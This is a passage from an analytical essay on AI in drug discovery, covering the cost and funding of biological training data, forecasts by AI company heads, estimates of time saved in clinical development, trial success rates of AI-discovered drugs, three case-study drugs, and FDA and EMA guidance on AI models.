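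Leaving out whole cell types would save more. If a model trained on 30 types could predict the rest, the supplies would cost about €2.4 million instead of €38 million. The small training set kaiko used in pathology gives some reason to hope that this is possible.

Naef and Bronstein (2026) argue in *Black-box data*, published in *Chemical Science*, that researchers should design some data for machines and give up human readability in exchange for scale. Luca Naef co-founded VantAI, a drug-discovery company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Biologists normally want a clear result from each experiment and pay for extra reads or repeats to get it, but a model can learn from a large number of faint results. A billion cells with 5,000 reads each would need only a tenth of the sequencing in the €41 million calculation, but a scientist looking at one of those cells would see mostly zeros.

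Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the question. If the errors are random, a model can learn as much from many poor measurements as from a few good ones. But batch effects don't average out, and they are harder to notice in data that people can't interpret by eye. Anyone who opened the "droopy" folder could see Sylvester Stallone in it, whereas no one can tell from looking at a table of mixed signals that half of the tubes were mislabelled. Such data need fuller provenance records than ordinary data, and a laboratory also has to measure some of the samples in the conventional way, both of which add to the price.

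### Who pays

In Shaywitz's summary of Scannell's economic argument, a company that invents a molecule can patent it and keep most of the proceeds, but if it proves that a laboratory test predicts what happens in patients, its competitors can use the test too.

Suppose it costs $50 million to validate a new liver test that would save each of 20 companies $10 million. The test is worth $200 million to the industry, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $40 million. If all 20 shared the cost, each would pay $2.5 million and come out $7.5 million ahead. But each would gain more by letting the others pay, so they may never validate the test. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for disease foundations, public funders and consortia in which rivals share early research.

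Biohub, the non-profit institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, is leading the largest current attempt to produce open data for models of the cell. It announced the $1.8 billion programme in *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for its own measurement technology and data, $100 million for research elsewhere |
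| US Department of Energy | Over $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| NIH | Over $500 million | Datasets that past federal spending has already produced |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | Measurement technology and new datasets |

Only about $1.3 billion of this is new spending, and Biohub (2026) had already pledged its share in April. NIH (2026) describes its part as using existing data resources. That work is useful, since combining old datasets requires common standards, but it doesn't add measurements. The Department of Energy's money comes through the Genesis Mission, a US programme on AI for science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) also includes a project that combines long-term health studies with chemical monitoring records to look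 for the causes of chronic disease.

A quarter of the new money would pay for the supplies to measure several billion cells, but the programme has other aims, including microscopes that image cells inside living tissue. According to 朱, Biohub wants the first large datasets in about a year and models with strong predictive power within five years.

In return for their $300 million, the companies have the data to themselves for a year, according to *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). Rives defended the arrangement, saying, "We have to have some incentive for commercial players". UK Biobank made a similar bargain over its genomes, which the four drug companies could use for nine months before other researchers. The public loses little from a year's delay, since a drug takes a decade to develop. But a year is a long time in AI, and academic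 teams will start training on the data after DeepMind has already trained its models on it.

Other funders are paying for data too. The OpenAI Foundation committed more than $125 million in September 2026 to public biomedical data for AI research. The Arc Institute, which began in 2021 with $650 million from private donors, makes its own perturbation data. It is also working with Biohub and Tahoe Therapeutics on a dataset of more than 120 million cells and 225,000 perturbation interactions, according to OncoDaily's *Biohub Partners with Tahoe Therapeutics and Arc Institute on Virtual Cell Models*. That is over 500 cells per interaction, five times the number in the worked example. Illumina is building a billion-cell atlas with drug companies, which should also help it sell sequencing machines.

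Many drug companies hold unpublished structures of proteins with candidate drugs attached, which public archives lack. Several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, are training a shared model on such structures without showing them to one another. They are working through the German company Apheris, and the model is based on OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold. It trains on each company's own computers in turn, and only the changes to its parameters leave the company. The members haven't published a budget. At $100,000 each, 10,000 such structures would cost $1 billion to replace, although the true cost is probably much lower because companies solve the same protein repeatedly with different compounds.

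An earlier project suggests that pooling data will bring modest gains. In MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 on a budget of €18.4 million, ten drug companies trained models on their combined records of how compounds behave in tests. The models improved, but mostly by a few per cent. Companies that pool data this way cannot inspect each other's measurements, so if one mislabels a batch, the others will get slightly worse models and be unable to find out why.

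## Whether better data will bring treatments sooner

Funders pay for biological data in the hope that patients will get better treatments sooner, and heads of AI companies have made bold forecasts of how much sooner. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years would begin only once "powerful AI" arrives, which he defined as systems more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields.

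Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Asked about the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not".

By September 2026 such forecasts had entered the argument over AI safety. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that advocates of AI were saying that slowing work on the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines. Hassabis had hoped to have some of his company Isomorphic's drugs in human trials by the end of 2025, but MedCity News reports that Isomorphic has moved its first trials to the end of 2026.

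Deep Phenotype cites a catalogue of 17,080 diseases, of which 92% have no approved drug. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If each untreated disease needed its own drug, approving them all would take about 30 years even at ten times that rate. Some drugs would treat several diseases, as Greka hopes, but many diseases would need more than one.

Amodei lists missing data among the obstacles that intelligence alone can't overcome. He expects AI systems to run experiments and invent new measuring tools, as biologists invented gene sequencing, so his forecast includes the work that Koller and Hudson want done. Hassabis's forecast of design in weeks relies more on the example of AlphaFold, which learned from existing measurements. Neither man thinks a model trained only on web data could cure diseases.

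### From candidate to launch

Koller's newsletter estimates how much time AI could cut from drug development. The estimate covers the period between a company choosing a candidate molecule and launching the drug, which takes 108 months in the 2010 model of drug development. A separate study reports 80.8 months from the first human dose to the application for approval and 16 months of review. Adding a year of preclinical work gives nearly the same total, 108.8 months.

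| Part of the timeline | Months | Share AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work needed before human trials | 12 | 10–25% | 1.2–3.0 |
| Trial operations, such as opening sites, recruiting and cleaning data | 26 | 40–60% | 10.4–15.6 |
| Treating and observing patients | 54 | None | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | None | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11–17% | 11.6–18.6 |

The shares in the third column are Koller's assumptions. She set the share for operations close to the 30–50% cuts that software vendors advertise because she thinks those claims mostly describe operations.

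Her operational category overstates how much time AI could save. The 54 months of observation come only from Phases II and III, so the 26 operational months include all 18 months of Phase I. Doctors spend much of Phase I giving volunteers rising doses and watching for side effects, which software can't speed up. If half of Phase I is observation, operations take 17 months and the total saving falls to between 7% and 12%.

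Koller errs in the other direction on recruitment, probably by more. Early patients are already taking the drug while a trial is still recruiting later ones, and she counts those overlapping months as observation. But a trial can't finish until its last patient does. Suppose recruitment takes 18 months, the recent average for company-sponsored Phase III trials, and doctors follow each patient for a year. The trial lasts 30 months, but biology sets the length of only the 12 months of follow-up. Recruiting twice as fast would end the trial nine months earlier. Doing this in both Phase II and Phase III would save 18 months, or 17% of the timeline, without any other improvement.

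Deep Phenotype allows for some of this. If observation takes 40% of the timeline instead of 50%, the saving rises to 15–23%.

AI may not be able to speed up recruitment that much. Average recruitment times grew from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to about 18 in 2016–2019, even though trial software was presumably improving. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and medical writing but not with "the big stuff", such as negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients there.

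The evidence on medical writing is also weak. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* collects companies' claims, including Merck's that the time to write the first draft of a trial report fell from 180 hours to 80. Each claim comes from a company that uses or sells the tool, and no one has independently replicated any of them. One of the most detailed, a 97% reduction at Takeda, is based on two cases and a historical estimate. Writing a trial report usually takes about four weeks, so even instant drafts after all three phases would save at most three months, under 3% of the 108 months.

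Koller's assumption that nothing can shorten review is an assumption about policy. The FDA aims to decide on priority applications within six months of accepting them and on standard applications within ten, so moving an application from standard to priority review can save four months without any AI.

Koller's estimate also leaves out the work before the candidate exists, when researchers find a molecule that acts on the target and improve it. This takes another 54 months in the 2010 model, and it is where AI has made the most visible difference. According to MedCity News, DSP-1181, a drug that Exscientia designed for the Japanese company Sumitomo, took about 12 months to design instead of roughly five years. If AI cut the 54 months to between 12 and 18, it would save 36 to 42 months, about twice Koller's highest estimate for all the later stages together. Including her estimated savings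 in those stages, the total saving would be between 29% and 37% of the full 162 months.

None of these figures includes the research that identifies a target, which can take decades and has no standard duration. Amodei's forecast depends most on shortening that research. Once a target is identified, even Koller's highest estimate of the time saved leaves about seven and a half years between candidate and launch, so only one generation of new drugs could go through trials in Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

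### Shortening the wait for results

The months of observation are less fixed than Koller's table suggests. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because they test drugs that barely work, and standard statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

patients in each group, where *δ* is the average improvement and *σ* is the spread between patients. An improvement of a quarter of the spread requires 256 patients per group. Doubling the improvement cuts that to 64, which makes recruitment much quicker.

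Patient selection can also help. Many heart disease trials run until a set number of patients have had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. If a trial needs 600 events and 5% of patients have one each year, it needs 12,000 patient-years, such as 6,000 people for two years. With the same number of people, a model that picked out patients with a 10% yearly risk would cut the trial from two years to one. The model would need training records that follow the right people for long enough. But the trial would provide little evidence about patients at lower risk.

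Pfizer and BioNTech's main Covid-19 vaccine trial began in late July 2020 and had its final efficacy result by mid-November, from 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers. The result came quickly because infections were common and the vaccine prevented nearly all of them. Alzheimer's disease progresses over years, and the drugs for it have had small effects at best, so the same methods would save much less time.

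Early markers of benefit could save the most time. A marker is something doctors can measure early, such as a protein in the blood, in place of an outcome that takes years to appear. Koller says better markers could make it possible to shorten part of the observation time. If they halved the 54 months of observation, the total saving would rise from 11–17% to 36–42%.

Regulators already accept some markers. Since the late 1990s, companies have won approval for HIV drugs by showing that they reduce the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see how many patients develop AIDS or die. But a marker that predicts illness in untreated people may not predict what a drug will do. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in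 a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

To validate a marker, researchers need trials that measured both the marker and the later outcome in the same treated patients, preferably with several different drugs. Care records and atlases of undisturbed cells can suggest markers but can't validate them, and a web page that calls a marker promising adds no evidence. Shaywitz points out that a proxy isn't a shortcut simply because it can be measured sooner. Trials that could validate a marker for a slow disease are themselves slow, so the marker would mainly save time for later drugs.

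### Where an improvement matters most

The August 2026 article by Bender, Shaywitz, Scannell and colleagues compares the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. In this comparison, raising the success rate in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, has the greatest effect. Bender reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 article with the same main title, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, which puts the quality of decisions about which compound to take forward above speed and cost.

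The 2010 model can show why, because it gives each stage a success rate and a cost as well as a duration. Between 24 and 25 projects have to start for each drug that reaches the market, and together they cost $873 million before interest. The table shows how much that cost would fall if a single stage improved by a fifth. It is a simplified calculation, separate from Bender's.

| Stage | Failure rate | Saving if a fifth fewer drugs fail | Saving if the stage costs a fifth less |
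|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical work | 31% | 3% | 1% |
| Phase I | 46% | 7% | 3% |
| Phase II | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Phase III | 30% | 7% | 5% |
| Regulatory review | 9% | 2% | 1% |

Drugs fail most often in Phase II, after the company has already paid for all the earlier work on them. At a 34% success rate, a company has to put 4.6 drugs through Phase II for each approval. If a fifth of the failures became successes, the success rate would be 47%, and 3.3 drugs would be enough. The company would also need fewer Phase I trials, animal studies and molecules.

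Speed matters to investors because they have to wait for a return. At the 11% annual cost of capital in the 2010 model, finishing Phase II six months earlier reduces the capitalized cost of earlier spending by about 5%. Six months may matter far more to a patient with a fatal disease, but only if the drug works.

The comparison measures how much each improvement would be worth, not how hard it would be to achieve. Cutting Phase II failures by a fifth could require new knowledge of a disease, while cutting preclinical costs by a fifth might require only better software. Easy improvements can be worth making even where they save less. Santoro (2026) goes too far when he writes that the search for molecules "was never the costly, failure-prone part" of making a medicine. In the 2010 model, about a third of the money is spent before human trials, though the larger share is spent later.

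### The clinical record

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues, a team centred on Boston Consulting Group, published the most cited count of how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. They screened the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the sample sizes, which most accounts leave out. In Phase I, 21 of 24 compounds (87.5%) succeeded, and in Phase II, four of ten did.

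With so few results, the true rates could be very different from those observed. The 95% confidence intervals are 68% to 97% for Phase I and 12% to 74% for Phase II. The Phase I interval is well above the 47% and 52% in the two recent industry estimates, but its lower end is only just above the 66% that Wong and colleagues found for 2000 to 2015. The Phase II interval includes rates much worse and much better than the industry's. If the usual rate is 29%, researchers would need about 140 Phase II results to show reliably that 40% is an improvement.

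The usual explanation for the gap between the phases is that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on its target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing molecules with suitable drug properties but hasn't yet made choosing a target less risky. This fits Koller's argument, although ten Phase II results are too few to prove it.

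A different explanation is that AI companies have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' caution that most of these programmes address established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Jayatunga's team also counted vaccines and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. Existing drugs have usually been through safety tests already, so they ought to pass Phase I.

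If both rates held, 35% of these drugs would still reach Phase III, compared with about 15% at the rates for 2011 to 2020 that Schuhmacher and colleagues quote. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* on the website of Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, says there is reason to believe that AI could further improve results in Phases II and III.

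Later counts are larger but don't provide comparable success rates. MedCity News reports that about 175 AI-originated programmes have entered human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 from an analysis presented at a cancer conference. The totals differ partly because there is no agreed definition of an AI-originated programme, and the FDA's records don't show whether AI helped to discover a drug.

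As of December 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had reached the market, apart from baricitinib, which was already on sale. MedCity News estimates that investors have put roughly $60 billion into AI drug discovery since 2019. A drug designed in 2019 would normally still be in trials, so the lack of approvals is not yet much evidence about whether the methods work.

### Three drugs and the data behind them

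| Drug and disease | How its developers found the target | How they found the molecule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | AI search of patient measurements and published text | Generative AI, with medicinal chemists | In Phase III |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Human genetics, then a rival's approved drug | Physics-based software and protein structures | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
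| REC-994, brain blood vessel malformations | No single target | AI analysis of cell images, which picked an existing compound | Dropped in May 2025 |

Rentosertib is the closest thing to a test of AI on both halves of the problem. The drug candidate is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used its PandaOmics platform to choose the protein TNIK as the target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company's scientists, describes the work.

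According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, PandaOmics's models learned from both patients' genomic and metabolic measurements and text such as scientific reports and trial results. The developers trained the models on data up to a cut-off date to check their predictions against what happened later. Filters then favoured proteins that a small, patentable molecule could block. Success in Phase III would be good evidence for combining measurements and text, but it wouldn't show which had mattered more.

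The Phase IIa trial gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. AJMC, a medical news site, reports confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo.

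The difference of about 119 ml is uncertain because each group had only about 18 people. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the true difference between −10 and 250 ml, which just includes no effect. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase III trial in July and had dosed the first patient by 9 September. According to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, the trial should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks, and mainly measure the yearly decline in their lung capacity. If recruitment takes the average 18 months, the last patient will finish in about March 2029. However quickly Insilico found the target, testing whether the drug works still requires treating patients for a year.

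Zasocitinib is further along, but it is a much weaker test of the argument. It blocks the protein TYK2. People born with a weakened version of TYK2 are less likely to get psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib (Sotyktu) had already shown that blocking the protein treats the disease. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, whose software uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind, and Takeda later bought the drug. Some lists of AI drugs include it, but others might not because its design relied heavily on physical simulation and measured protein structures.

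At week 16 of the trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Linda Stein Gold, a dermatologist who led the trial, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and to how long it blocks IL-23, an immune signal. A better molecule can therefore make a large difference to patients when the target is right.

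Takeda reports that 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib in its Phase III studies had an adverse event by week 16, compared with 46.9% on placebo. Respiratory infections, colds and acne were the most common. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Approval would provide little evidence about AI's ability to find targets, though it would probably prompt headlines about the first AI-designed medicine.

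REC-994 is a harder case for people who favour measured data. Cerebral cavernous malformations are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain, and faults in any of three genes can cause them. The American company Recursion began with work in which scientists switched off one of those genes in human blood vessel cells, photographed the cells, and used software to search for compounds that made them look healthy again. The work therefore used perturbation data on a disease with a clear genetic cause.

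The drug met its safety goal in Phase II, but Recursion discontinued it in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to show a sustained improvement. Andrew Ryscavage, in MedCity News, blames data that show how a disease looks but not its mechanism. He may be right, but the experiment did start from the cause of the disease. A likelier weakness is that a healthier-looking cell in a dish was a poor predictor of what would happen to an established malformation in a person's brain, the problem Scannell and Bender describe.

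Sumitomo stopped work on DSP-1181 earlier, after Phase I, even though its safety profile was favourable, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so this isn't clear evidence against the AI that designed it, but it does show that a fast start doesn't guarantee a treatment.

Intismeran, a personalised cancer vaccine, uses AI quite differently. Merck and Moderna announced in 2026 that it had met its goals in a Phase III trial alongside Merck's drug Keytruda. Laboratories sequence each patient's tumour, and an algorithm chooses which of its mutations the vaccine should target. Primack and Rychlewski regard this as a decision about individual patients more than as drug development. The vaccine is still a strong case for measurement, because the algorithm could not learn which mutations one patient's tumour has from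 general writing about melanoma.

### What regulators ask about data

The FDA set out its approach in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It asks a company to do seven things:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define its "context of use", which covers what the model will do and what other evidence will accompany it.
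3. Assess the risk, based on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial volunteers have a low risk of a life-threatening side effect and can go home after a dose. The FDA considers this use high risk because the model alone determines who is not monitored in hospital, and a mistake could kill someone.

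For such a model, the company should describe how it collected, processed and labelled the training data. The data should be relevant, with enough representative patients, and reliable, which the FDA defines as accurate, complete and traceable. Kaggle's stroke table could not meet this standard because nobody can trace its data. The company should also test the model on data not used to develop it.

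The guidance leaves out drug discovery. A company that finds a target by training a model on scraped web pages doesn't have to account for those pages, because the FDA will judge the drug on its laboratory tests and trials. This seems sensible, since a bad target mostly costs the company money and a trial can reveal the mistake. But the rules on provenance then don't apply at the stage where developers are most likely to use web data.

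The EMA takes a similar view. In its 2024 paper on AI in the life of a medicine, it treats discovery as low risk unless the results become part of the evidence in an application. In January 2026, the two agencies published joint principles that call for documented provenance and tie the amount of checking to the model's context of use and risk.

The EMA and the FDA have already accepted an AI tool for use in trials, the EMA in March 2025 and the FDA that December. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies from patients with a serious fatty liver disease, and a pathologist then accepts or rejects each score. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. Pathologists often disagree about these biopsies, so more consistent scores could let a trial detect a drug's effect with fewer patients.

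### Data or time

Hassabis's forecast about designing drugs in weeks depends least on new data. Chemists already have large collections of protein structures and binding measurements, and zasocitinib is an example of good design for a known target. Knowing the data's provenance still helps, for example in removing unreliable assays, but better records would mostly refine a design process that already works.

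A higher success rate in Phase II depends far more on data. Developers need to know which measurements predict what happens in patients, and they can't work that out without knowing which cells, doses and people the measurements came from. REC-994 suggests that traceable data aren't enough on their own. Early markers depend on data in the same way, and because regulators demand traceable data, a company that can't show where its marker data came from will have to wait for the slower outcome.

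Trial recruitment depends partly on care records good enough to find eligible patients, and partly on hospital staff and people's willingness to volunteer. Review times depend on rules and staffing.

Trial time is the first obstacle to curing all disease within a decade. With Koller's highest saving, and a decade counted from Hassabis's interview in April 2025, companies would have to choose the successful drug candidate for every disease by about November 2027. Markers that halved the observation time would extend that deadline to early 2030.
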